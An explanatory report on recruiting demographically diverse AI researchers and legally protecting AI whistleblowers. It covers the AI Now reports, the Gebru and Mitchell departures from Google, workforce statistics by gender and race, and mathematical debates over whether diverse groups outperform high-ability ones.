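# Diversity in the AI Research Workforce and Whistleblower Protection for AI Researchers

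## What are the two proposals and where did they come from?

Reformers have made two proposals about the AI research workforce, the people who design, train, test and study AI systems in companies, universities and institutes. One is to recruit researchers of different genders and ethnicities, so that more points of view shape the work. The other is to protect AI workers by law when they report dangers or misconduct. People argue for both on several grounds, but each depends mainly on a factual claim, and it helps to state that claim in a form that evidence could contradict.

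The diversity proposal is based on the claim that recruiting people of different genders and ethnicities widens the range of viewpoints in AI research. On this view, demographic diversity (variety in gender, race, ethnicity or national origin) should bring cognitive diversity (variety in how people frame problems, what they know and which methods they use). If so, more diverse groups should ask questions and find faults that more uniform groups of similar skill miss. The claim would be false if the new recruits framed problems the same way as everyone else because they had all passed through the same few graduate programmes.

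The whistleblower proposal rests on the claim that legal protection leads workers to report concerns that would otherwise stay inside their companies. The claim would be false if the people who speak up would have done so anyway, or if the others keep quiet for reasons no law can address, such as fear of a bad reputation with future employers.

Both proposals assume that people outside AI companies depend on what insiders notice and are willing to say. A regulator or journalist can try out a released product, but can seldom see the training data, internal test results or secret projects. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) described how workers that year told journalists about secret projects, which gave outside researchers and campaigners better information for analysing them. This kind of disclosure requires someone inside the company to recognise a problem and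 then risk speaking about it. Wider recruitment should make it more likely that someone recognises the problem, and legal protection should reduce the risk of reporting it.

The assumption has limits. In *Race and Gender*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru describes a 2018 study in which she and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' systems for classifying faces by gender. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 35.5% of darker-skinned women. The two could find this without a leak because the products were on the market. Outsiders depend on insiders most when they have nothing to test, as with unreleased models and confidential contracts.

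### Better research and fair access to jobs

The claim about viewpoints is an epistemic argument, meaning it concerns what a field comes to know. There is also a fairness argument. It is that employers owe women and members of ethnic minorities an equal chance at well-paid and influential jobs, whatever effect their presence has on research. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) put fairness first. They wrote that exclusion deprives people of resources and opportunities, and that this alone makes the problem urgent. They then added that discrimination in AI workplaces also affects people outside them, through the systems built there.

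The epistemic and fairness arguments need different evidence. A study that found mixed teams no better at spotting faults would weaken the epistemic argument but not the fairness argument. Proof that a laboratory discriminates in hiring would support the fairness argument, but it would not be evidence of how good or bad its research is.

They can also recommend different things. A company that wants only a wider range of viewpoints might recruit for political opinion or academic training and leave the gender and ethnic make-up of its staff as it is. West and colleagues objected that talk of cognitive diversity treats all differences as equal and ignores the history of who has been shut out. One of their examples is the AI advisory council that Google set up in 2019. Google appointed Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, ostensibly for "diversity of thought", and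 a group of employees protested against her positions on LGBTQ people and immigrants. James is also a Black woman, so the dispute was not simply between diversity of viewpoint and demographic diversity. The objection is a good one on grounds of fairness, but someone who cares only about viewpoints could accept the history and still ask whether demographic variety supplies viewpoints that other kinds of recruitment do not.

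The whistleblower proposal has a similar split, though people point it out less often. An employer who punishes an honest warning wrongs the person who gave it, even if the warning would have changed nothing.

### Terms

Several terms recur in the debate over protection.

- A *whistleblower* is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Christopher Wylie, who helped expose Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, is a well-known case.
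- *Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer imposes because someone made a report. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, alleged an instance in a letter that Fortune (2019) described: two months after she helped organise a walkout, Google told her that it would demote her and take away half her staff.
- A *protected disclosure* is a report whose content, recipient and basis meet the conditions under which a law forbids retaliation. If a law covers only warnings to a regulator, an engineer who writes to the regulator has made one, and an engineer who sends the same letter to a newspaper has not.
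- A *non-disclosure agreement*, or NDA, is a contract that forbids revealing specified confidential information. It might stop an engineer from publishing the test results of an unreleased model.
- A *non-disparagement agreement* is a contract that forbids criticising a company, even with public information. It might stop a former researcher from writing that the company's published safety policy is weak.

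Reports may also be internal, to a manager or a company hotline, or external, to a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider.

### The AI Now reports

The two proposals appeared together in the work of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University founded by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. The diversity proposal came first. The institute's 2016 report, as summarised by Boing Boing (2016), asked for more diverse AI researchers and for changes to two US computer laws so that they would not obstruct independent audits. The institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) called on companies, universities and conferences to release data on how many women and members of minorities took part in AI research, since nobody could measure progress without it.

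The proposal to protect whistleblowers came in 2018, after a year of protest inside technology companies. Google employees had campaigned against Project Maven, a contract to apply the company's image recognition to military drone footage, and against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. In November about 20,000 of them walked out over sexual harassment and discrimination. Whittaker, who then worked at both Google and the institute, helped organise the walkout. Her reports with the institute are therefore partly the work of someone who had first-hand knowledge of the protests and a stake in them.

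Whittaker and colleagues made ten recommendations that December. In the fifth, they asked technology companies to protect conscientious objectors, employees who organise, and "ethical whistleblowers". They said workers should have the right to know what they are building and to refuse to build it without being punished. In the seventh, they asked companies to go beyond the "pipeline model", the practice of training and hiring more diverse candidates. They thought hiring was important, but argued that this model overlooks how people are harassed or undervalued at work once hired. They wanted companies to end unequal pay and opportunity and to be open about hiring and retention.

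Neither recommendation quite matches the proposal that later grew from it. The fifth was a request to companies, which can withdraw voluntary promises, and the demand for a statute came later. In the seventh, recruitment was only one part of the remedy. This matters for testing the diversity proposal because hiring figures will overstate the range of views that reaches the research if newcomers leave quickly or learn to keep quiet.

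Whittaker and colleagues linked the makeup of the workforce to its products by citing an experimental Amazon system for ranking job candidates. Amazon had trained the system on its own hiring history, and the system marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The case shows how an imbalance in a workforce can bias a product through its training data. It is weaker evidence that a more varied team would have caught the fault sooner, since Amazon's engineers found it themselves and the company dropped the tool when they could not fix it.

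*Discriminating Systems* followed in April 2019. West and colleagues called workforce discrimination and biased AI systems "two versions of the same problem" and argued that neither could be solved without work on the other. At the time, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. West and colleagues drew on a year-long review of existing literature and supported their claim of a feedback loop between workplace and product mainly by setting examples side by side. They did not compare the output of mixed and uniform teams. They also questioned whether a more diverse staff would "necessarily address the deeper structural challenges" that AI systems pose to communities.

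The report makes twelve recommendations, eight about workplaces and four about AI systems. None covers whistleblower protection, although the report credits whistleblowers with bringing much of the evidence of harassment into public view. Later that year, the institute's next annual report, excerpted in Explore AI Ethics (2019), included a right for technology workers to know what they are building and to contest harmful uses of it.

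In the month that *Discriminating Systems* was published, Whittaker alleged that Google had retaliated against her. After a protest that she helped to organise, Google had already disbanded the council to which it had appointed James. According to the letter that Fortune reported, the company then told Whittaker that she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including her work at the institute. VentureBeat responded by asking what protection people had if they spoke out about AI ethics.

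### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

In late 2020, the case of Timnit Gebru at Google raised the concerns behind both proposals. Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She had co-founded the nonprofit Black in AI and was, by her own account, the first Black woman to work as a research scientist at Google. She had written a paper with Google colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and submitted it to a conference. In November her managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Her employment ended on December 2.

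Google's account comes from Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, whose email to staff appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including the names of everyone Dean and another manager had consulted. She said she would leave and work on an end date if Google refused. Google refused, and Dean described her departure as a resignation that the company accepted.

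Gebru says that Google fired her. In the email to colleagues that Platformer also printed, she wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. More than 30 researchers had received it for comment. Her managers would not tell her who had objected, and offered only to have the objections read to her from a confidential document. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to settle her last day at the company after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she came back. Fortune (2020) reported her saying that managers gave a different reason for acting immediately, which was her message to an internal women's mailing list accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity.

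These accounts are partly compatible. Gebru could have warned the policy staff early and still have missed the formal review period. Even in Dean's version, she proposed agreeing on a leaving date, so Google chose to make her exit immediate. It is harder to tell from outside whether the review was ordinary quality control or an effort to suppress an awkward paper. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that Google finished investigating the departure in February 2021 but did not publish the findings. Google did announce policy changes, including one that tied executives' pay to diversity goals.

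Google fired Mitchell on February 19, the day it announced those changes. It had locked her out of its network in January, as Kahn (2021) reported. The company accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination. Both accounts may be accurate, because a worker can break a confidentiality rule while gathering evidence for a complaint. Mitchell had also publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* quotes her on the "domino effect of trauma" it caused.

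The case is an awkward test of either proposal. The Ethical AI team was unusually diverse and often produced work that challenged common practice in the field, as the diversity proposal predicts. But Google had also hired these people to study ethics, so it is unclear how much their backgrounds, rather than their assignment, shaped the work. The disputed paper still reached the public when a conference published it in March 2021, according to VentureBeat, with no Google authors named on it.

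It is also unclear whether a whistleblower law would have covered Gebru. She had written a research paper and complained to colleagues about its handling and about how few women her organisation hired, but she had not gone to a regulator. When the Institute for the Future of Work considered what British law would have offered her, it started with claims of race discrimination.

### The calls for protection

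Two days before her employment ended, Gebru asked in a tweet quoted by Fortune whether anyone was working on regulation to protect ethical AI researchers, "similar to whistleblower protection". Without it, she suggested, nobody could trust research done under censorship and intimidation. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal retaliation, MIT Technology Review reported.

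Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, told VentureBeat that existing law was "totally insufficient". She feared that companies would hire the most talented critics and then silence them, and thought trade secrecy claims gave employers a powerful way to do so. Others interviewed by VentureBeat were more cautious. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a company that audits algorithms, supported more protection but thought companies should first give staff a way to dissent internally, with whistleblowing as a last resort. J. Khadijah Abdurahman of Columbia University asked which workers such a law would protect. She wanted a movement that included content moderators and warehouse staff as well as researchers, and found the focus on whistleblower law too defensive.

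In March 2021 the group behind the Google walkout wrote to state and national lawmakers. The letter, as quoted by Whistleblower Network News, called the legal provision for whistleblowing at technology companies "wholly insufficient" and asked for protection for "researchers and other tech workers". The AI Now Institute had treated such protection as a matter of company policy in 2018, but the group now wanted legislation. The idea also had a less expected supporter in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. VentureBeat noted that, a week before the letter, the commission had recommended that the government protect workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

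Later in 2021 Gebru called for anti-discrimination law and stronger whistleblower protection together. Brown reports Gebru's view, in *Ex-Google researcher*, that companies rich enough to pay for expensive AI research can also suppress results that embarrass them. Gebru's reason for linking the two proposals, in remarks that MIT Sloan published, was that people from marginalised groups are the ones who foresee how a system may do harm, because they have had experiences that others have not. If she is right, a company that drives such people out loses warnings that its remaining staff would not think to give, and a law that protects only the remaining staff cannot bring those people back. Current and former employees of AI companies renewed the call for protection in an open letter in 2024.

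## Who does AI research today?

According to 2019 figures, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. West and colleagues put women at 18% of authors at leading AI conferences. Newer figures mostly fall between a fifth and a third, but much of the difference comes from counting other groups of people. In groups counted year after year, women's share has mostly stayed flat, with university professors as the main exception.

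### Authors, doctoral graduates and professors

The largest recent count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people by visible output such as papers and new models. In 2025, women were 27.7% of AI authors and inventors in the United States. Across the 21 countries with data, which do not include China, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and in almost all of them it had not changed since 2010.

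The difference of nearly ten points between Zeki's 27.7% and the 18% of 2019 does not establish a rise, because the two figures cover different groups. Zeki counted about 220,000 people in the United States alone, a much broader group than those who publish at the leading conferences, and its own series shows no such rise. Finding out whether the figure for conference authors has changed would require a new count made in the same way as the old one.

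Women's share of new AI doctorates depends heavily on which degrees count as AI. WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024) reports that women earned 20.4% of US doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2023. Stanford HAI puts their share in 2024 at 31% for a longer list of degrees relevant to AI software, including computer programming and applied mathematics, and at 24% for degrees relevant to AI hardware, such as electrical engineering. Few students take a doctorate with AI in its name, and the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* found that only 4 of 136 North American university departments housed one.

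Computer science therefore often serves as a proxy for AI, which is reasonable because AI and machine learning are the most common specialties among new computing doctorates. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, women earned 23.6% of computer science doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024–25, counting only graduates of known gender. Among departments that reported every year, the number of doctorates rose by half between 2020 and 2025, while women's share stayed about the same.

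In the same survey, women accounted for 24% of applications, 26% of offers, 25% of new students and 25% of graduates across all computing doctorates. These figures cover different people at each stage in a single year, not one class over time. Still, the shares are so similar that the gender gap probably arises mainly before people apply for a doctorate, which matters for deciding where to recruit.

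Women's share also falls with seniority. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics* puts women at 28.3% of assistant professors of computing in 2025, 23.2% of associate professors and 20.3% of full professors. Some of this reflects age, since full professors trained when fewer women entered the field. The clearest recent change has also been among full professors. In departments that replied every year, women's share of these posts rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025. Women hold a larger share of teaching professorships (34.0%) than of research posts outside the tenure track (22.5%), so an average for all faculty overstates women's share in research.

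### Company research staff

The 2019 figures for AI research staff at Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, appear to be the latest available. Both companies and Microsoft have since stopped sharing workforce diversity data after about a decade of doing so, according to Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025). Microsoft confirmed to ESG Dive (2025) that it had stopped. In HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), its communications chief said the company had moved on to "stories, videos, and insights", which don't let outsiders calculate percentages. Disclosure is also declining in other industries. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025) found that a smaller share of large US companies disclosed figures on women in their workforce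 in 2025 than in 2024, amid growing legal and political scrutiny.

Even the old company diversity reports showed little about who does AI research. Google's put women at 32.8% of leadership roles in 2024, Black employees at 5.7% of the workforce and Latino employees at 7.5% (Fortune, 2025), but these figures include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. British law still requires employers with at least 250 staff to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay. Google does so, but a pay gap does not show how many women do research.

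OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to publish comparable figures. In *OpenAI's Female Staff Complain of Gender Disparity After Murati Exit*, Palazzolo cites two former OpenAI employees who said that, after two senior women left, some of the remaining women were concerned that managers were doing too little to promote and retain them.

LinkedIn profiles are the nearest substitute for company data. LinkedIn figures published in August 2026 and reported by CIO Dive show that women made up 26% of people hired into US AI jobs in 2025 and half of those hired into other jobs. Among technical staff, the share was 18%. WomenTech Network gives the job title for this group as "Member of Technical Staff", which several AI laboratories use for both researchers and engineers. The 18% is slightly higher than the old figures for Facebook and Google, but it covers many employers, includes engineers who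 do no research and describes only new hires. According to HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*, women hold only 13% of executive posts at AI companies in 27 countries, about 15 percentage points less than at comparable companies outside AI.

### Race and country

People who train as AI researchers in the United States are diverse in national origin. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of those who earned AI software doctorates there in 2024 were international students. The resident students are much less diverse in race. Among the 537 resident computer science PhD graduates whose race the Computing Research Association recorded in 2024–25, 58% were white, 31% were Asian, 5% were Hispanic (26 people) and 3% were Black (14 people). Three of the Black graduates and two of the Hispanic graduates were women.

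The pattern among professors is similar. Of computing faculty whose residency status the universities reported, 2.2% were Black residents and 2.8% Hispanic residents. Laberge, Wapman and colleagues calculate that Black, Hispanic and Native faculty in US computing are underrepresented by a factor of more than five relative to the population. Whether a department counts as diverse can therefore depend on whether people judge it by national origin or by US racial groups.

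In Stanford HAI's data, more AI authors and inventors moved to the United States than left it in 2025. But the net inflow, as a 12-month rolling average, had fallen from a peak of about 325 people in 2022 to 26. Stanford HAI also expects fewer international graduates because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment.

Institutions in China contributed to 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, those in Europe to 11.1% and those in the United States to 7.3%. Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for 1.2% and Sub-Saharan Africa for 0.8%. The United States had 46 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 64 in 2021, and China had 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

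### Fairness topics and the rest of language research

An average for a whole field can hide large differences between its parts. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked for such differences in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint chose 15 keywords. Three concerned fairness ("bias", "fairness" and "ethics"), and the other 12 came from an earlier study's list of the most common terms in NLP papers, after Tint removed terms that did not name a research topic.

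For each keyword, Tint searched the author pages of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, and took the 50 authors the search engine ranked as most relevant. That gave 750 people, none of whom appeared under two keywords. Tint recorded each person's gender, mainly from pronouns in biographies and profiles, and the continent of their current institution.

| Keyword | Women (%) | At institutions in Asia (%) |
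|---|---:|---:|
| *Fairness topics* | | |
| Bias | 40 | 12 |
| Ethics | 34 | 6 |
| Fairness | 30 | 12 |
| *Other topics* | | |
| Question answering | 40 | 20 |
| Language models | 22 | 26 |
| Neural networks | 20 | 24 |
| Sentiment analysis | 20 | 16 |
| Segmentation | 20 | 32 |
| Optimisation | 18 | 34 |
| Word embeddings | 18 | 32 |
| Entity recognition | 14 | 48 |
| Machine translation | 12 | 38 |
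| Relation extraction | 12 | 24 |
| Semantic parsing | 10 | 6 |
| Speech recognition | 8 | 18 |

Women made up an average of 34% of authors in the fairness topics (52 of 150) and 18% in the others (107 of 600), a gap too wide for a few unusual authors to explain. The figures for single keywords are much less reliable, because one author shifts them by two percentage points. Question answering, in which a system answers questions asked in ordinary language, is an exception, with as large a share of women as bias research. Without it, the average for the other topics falls below 16%.

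The fairness topics had the most women, but they were not the most varied in every respect. Only 10% of authors in these topics worked at Asian institutions, compared with about 27% in other topics, while 48% worked at North American institutions, compared with 40% in other topics. Tint grants that this arguably makes fairness research less diverse, but points out that it drew on more continents. That second point rests on only three researchers in Oceania and one in Africa, and none of the 750 worked in South America. The evidence for the smaller share of authors at Asian institutions is much stronger.

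The sample has other limits. It favours people who publish often and recently, so it poorly represents students and company engineers who publish nothing. The ranking comes from a commercial search engine whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect. "Bias" also has a technical meaning in statistics, so the keyword search may have included some researchers who do not study fairness. Tint collected no data on race.

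Tint offers several explanations for the gap. People most affected by a lack of diversity may choose to study it. Fairness groups may also be more welcoming, and students tend to follow role models of their own gender or background, so an early imbalance can reinforce itself. Professors may favour students who resemble them, which would keep students who don't out of other topics. Tint adds that in language research, datasets and models support only a few languages well, so speakers of other languages may have to work on language coverage before they can work on anything else.

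All of these explanations are plausible, but the study measured a gap at one point in time and did not test its cause. The result for question answering is hard to explain by self-selection, because question answering has no special connection to fairness. Role models or a few welcoming research groups could explain it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow students as they choose their topics.

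Tint calls the openness of fairness research a success and does not regard the concentration of women there as bad in itself, but it can make NLP as a whole look more diverse than its other subfields are. If new recruits mostly join fairness groups, women's share of NLP could rise while the makeup of the teams that build speech recognition stays the same. Tint therefore wants conferences to publish their figures by subfield. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the archive, last published membership statistics for 2017, when 24% of members were women. It did not break those statistics down by topic.

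### How the counts go wrong

*Bridging the Divide* (Vargas-Solar, 2025) describes the data on the AI workforce as fragmented and incomplete, with few breakdowns by race or region. As a result, old figures stay in use. For example, the paper's figure for women's share of AI professionals worldwide, 22%, also appears in a 2018 World Economic Forum report.

Many large studies infer gender from first names because looking up hundreds of thousands of people is impractical. This works better for some names than others. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, and a Chinese name written in the Latin alphabet loses the characters that might have indicated gender. If a study drops the doubtful names, it loses many East Asian researchers, and its results describe only the people who remain. Tint relied on pronouns instead and left only one person unclassified. But this method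 is slow, and it can misclassify people who use different pronouns at work. It can also miss transgender authors who have published under more than one name.

A researcher's institution is also an unreliable guide to their origin. A Kenyan researcher at a university in Toronto counts as North American in Tint's data, and the low figure for Asian institutions in fairness research does not mean that few people of Asian origin work on fairness. Stanford HAI also assigns papers to countries by affiliation, but its database had no country for 39% of AI publications in 2024. It attributes the recent jump in missing entries to changes in record-keeping. These gaps could account for part of the three-percentage-point fall in the US share of publications that year.

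Data on race are worse. Universities gave neither residency nor race for 410 of the 1,909 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024–25. Another 962 were nonresidents, whom the survey does not sort by race, so a Nigerian student on a visa is not counted among the Black graduates. The 14 Black residents are 0.7% of all graduates but 2.6% of residents of known race, and either figure could be reported as the Black share. The survey publisher's summary of faculty mistakenly gives 1.1% each for Black and Hispanic professors, which is the figure for full professors only. The full table has the 2.2% and 2.8% given above.

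The set of universities that reply also changes from year to year. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the source of all these degree and faculty figures, 141 of 226 departments responded. The response rate rose from 50% to 62% in a year, but only because the association invited fewer departments; the number of replies fell from 157 to 141. Large research departments may also reply more consistently than others. To keep such shifts from looking like real change, the association now calculates most trends from departments that answered every year. These trends are more reliable than a comparison of two annual totals, but they may not hold for departments that reply only occasionally.

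### AI safety staff and research led by AI

The number of people working on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is uncertain. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated from the staffing of AI companies that those who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. In a group of 300 people, replacing 15 men with 15 women would raise women's share by five points, so a percentage from one year could soon be out of date. Figures from neighbouring fields may not be reliable substitutes, because those fields differ from one another. Safety research shares a concern about harm with fairness research and many of its methods with the rest of machine learning, but in Tint's sample women's share of fairness topics was almost twice as high as elsewhere.

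Staff counts also leave out research done by AI. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the exact figure is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But if it is roughly right, a staff count is a poorer guide to who shapes research than it was a year ago. More influence then goes to the people who choose the questions, decide which results to trust and train the model. Many of them are probably senior, and in LinkedIn's data women were 20% of those hired as heads of AI, compared with 26% of AI hires overall. A company could therefore hire more diverse junior staff without much changing who directs its research.

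## Why might a more varied workforce notice more?

Changing who works in AI research would improve the research only if it changed what researchers look for or notice. People with different backgrounds may choose different problems to study and know different facts about how systems fail. They may also make different mistakes, so one person catches what another misses.

### Problems and failures

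Researchers can work on only a few of the problems worth studying, and they tend to pick from those they have come across. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) compares two genetic disorders of similar severity: sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, and cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients. The US National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis. Less research produces less data, and nobody can train a useful model without data, so researchers who start from existing records will keep returning to the diseases that already have good ones. Clinics also seldom record menstrual cycles, although the cycle affects many aspects of health. Someone who has had to manage a condition that varies with the cycle is more likely to ask why the data leave it out.

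Researchers do not set these priorities alone, though. Cystic fibrosis also attracts hundreds of times more private money than sickle cell disease, and a newcomer who wants to study sickle cell still has to persuade a funder.

Knowing how systems fail is useful because the usual measures of performance can hide a failure. Chen and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury that researchers built from the records of 703,782 adults. Women made up 6.38% of the patients in its training data, and it performed worse for them. Suppose a model tested on the same mix of patients were right for 90% of men and 70% of women. Its overall accuracy would be 88.7%, which would hide the gap. Anyone on the team could calculate accuracy separately for men and women, but someone has to think of it, and a person who has seen doctors miss an illness in women has a reason to. Even then, the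 data needed for the comparison may not exist. Canada and France do not record race in their national health databases, so a researcher who suspected a racial gap could not look for it there.

### When errors cancel out

The value of making different mistakes is easiest to see when a group estimates a number by averaging its members' guesses. The group's error then obeys an exact identity:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

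In symbols, if θ is the true value, s₁ to sₙ are the estimates and c is their average:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

This follows from splitting each member's error into the group's error, c − θ, and the member's distance from the group, sᵢ − c. Squaring the members' errors and averaging them gives the group's squared error plus the average squared distance plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because distances from an average add up to zero.

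Here are three groups trying to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10:

| Estimates | Group's estimate | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 14, 12, 15 | 13.7 | 15 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| 6, 12, 30 | 16 | 140 | 104 | 36 |

If the true value is 10, guesses of 6 and 14 are equally wrong. But when the other two members of a group guess too high, replacing a guess of 14 with a guess of 6 brings the group's average closer to the truth. The squared error of the average falls from about 13.4 to 1, although no member is more accurate.

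More variety does not always help, because changing the estimates generally changes both terms on the right-hand side, as Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. In the last row of the table, the guess of 15 has become 30. The variance is more than seven times as large as in the first row, but the group's error has risen from 1 to 36. The group's squared error can never exceed the average individual squared error, so the worst possible result improves when members are more accurate, but not when they are only more varied. The ideal recruit is therefore about as accurate as the existing staff and tends to be wrong in a different direction.

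Much AI research involves looking for faults, and it may be enough for one person to find each fault. If three reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they always miss the same faults, the figure is 20%, the same as for one reviewer.

In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, the mathematicians Geller and Misiurewicz model two people working on a problem. Each person has two of 20 possible skills, and each skill works half the time. When only one of the 20 skills can solve the problem, a pair with the same two skills succeeds 7.5% of the time on average, and a pair with no skills in common succeeds 10% of the time. If the identical pair's skills work 70% of the time instead, their success rate rises only to 9.1%. On the easiest problems, which any of the 20 skills can solve, this abler pair succeeds 99% of the time,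 compared with 94% for the varied pair. Ability and variety both help, and in this example variety matters more when the problem is hard.

Variety matters even more in their model of defence, where a team must block every line of attack. Suppose two defenders can each block ten of 20 lines, with a 70% chance of success on each, and an attacker picks two lines at random. The defenders stop both attacks 49% of the time if they cover different lines, but only about 20% of the time if they cover the same ones. Testing an AI model before release is arguably closer to defence than to ordinary problem solving, because a single missed fault can cause harm.

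### Can diverse groups beat the ablest?

Geller and Misiurewicz treat ability and variety as two separate advantages. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the bolder claim that a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. People often cite this result as mathematical proof that diversity is valuable.

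"Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers" relies mainly on a computer simulation. The simulation had 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated solver had three step lengths, chosen from 1 to 12. A solver tried its steps in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a group, each solver started where the last one had stopped, and the search ended when no member could improve the result. On average, groups of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.56 and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. But the solvers differed little in individual ability, so choosing them at random sacrificed little. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst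 scored 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It has four conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution is not the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a group size and a larger pool size for which a random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers in the pool. The proof relies on drawing the same solver many times. A large enough random group will include solvers who can improve any solution short of the best, so it always reaches the best one. In a large enough pool, the group of top solvers consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails to reach the best solution.

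The best-known criticism is *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson. She found that the theorem was false as stated, because it also needs a condition that no two solutions have the same value. Without it, a solver can move from one solution to another that is no better. She also argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. A die with a different solver on each face illustrates the argument. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver more than fifty times, so the best fifty of those throws are all copies of one solver. Six different solvers working together unsurprisingly beat one solver copied fifty times. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant, and if it could, they would divide up the work, whereas fifty copies in the theorem achieve no more than one.

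Romaniega took the criticism further by proving a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In it, one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and two members can reach a deadlock by reversing each other's changes. Under these assumptions, the more able group does better. Romaniega offers the theorem only as evidence that the choice of assumptions decides the result, not as a truth about society.

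Defenders replied that the missing condition is easy to add. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thought she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. The corrected theorem is valid, but that does not make it useful to an employer. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but consider the theorem a weak claim, because it establishes only that suitable group sizes exist and gives no guidance on any real team.

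The simulation has held up better. Thompson reproduced it but thought randomness explained the result. Groups she assembled to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, traced this to a flaw in the measure, which compares step lengths position by position. It counts a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both use the same three steps. Groups that Grim and colleagues designed to cover as many step lengths as possible did better than random ones. Thompson was right to distrust the measure, but the range of methods in a group explains its success better than randomness does.

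Grim and colleagues also found a more serious limit in Hong and Page's model. Its points had random values, so a solver that did well on one circle was no more likely to do well on the next, and the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and once the values were smooth enough, the best performers narrowly beat random groups. Random groups regained the lead when solvers could draw on a wider range of step lengths. Reijula and Kuorikoski noticed that in nearly half of cases, the members of the original random groups had all 12 step lengths between them, so the group could search almost exhaustively. In their own improved model, high-ability groups did better when groups were small and tasks were simple, while random groups did slightly better when groups were larger and tasks were complex.

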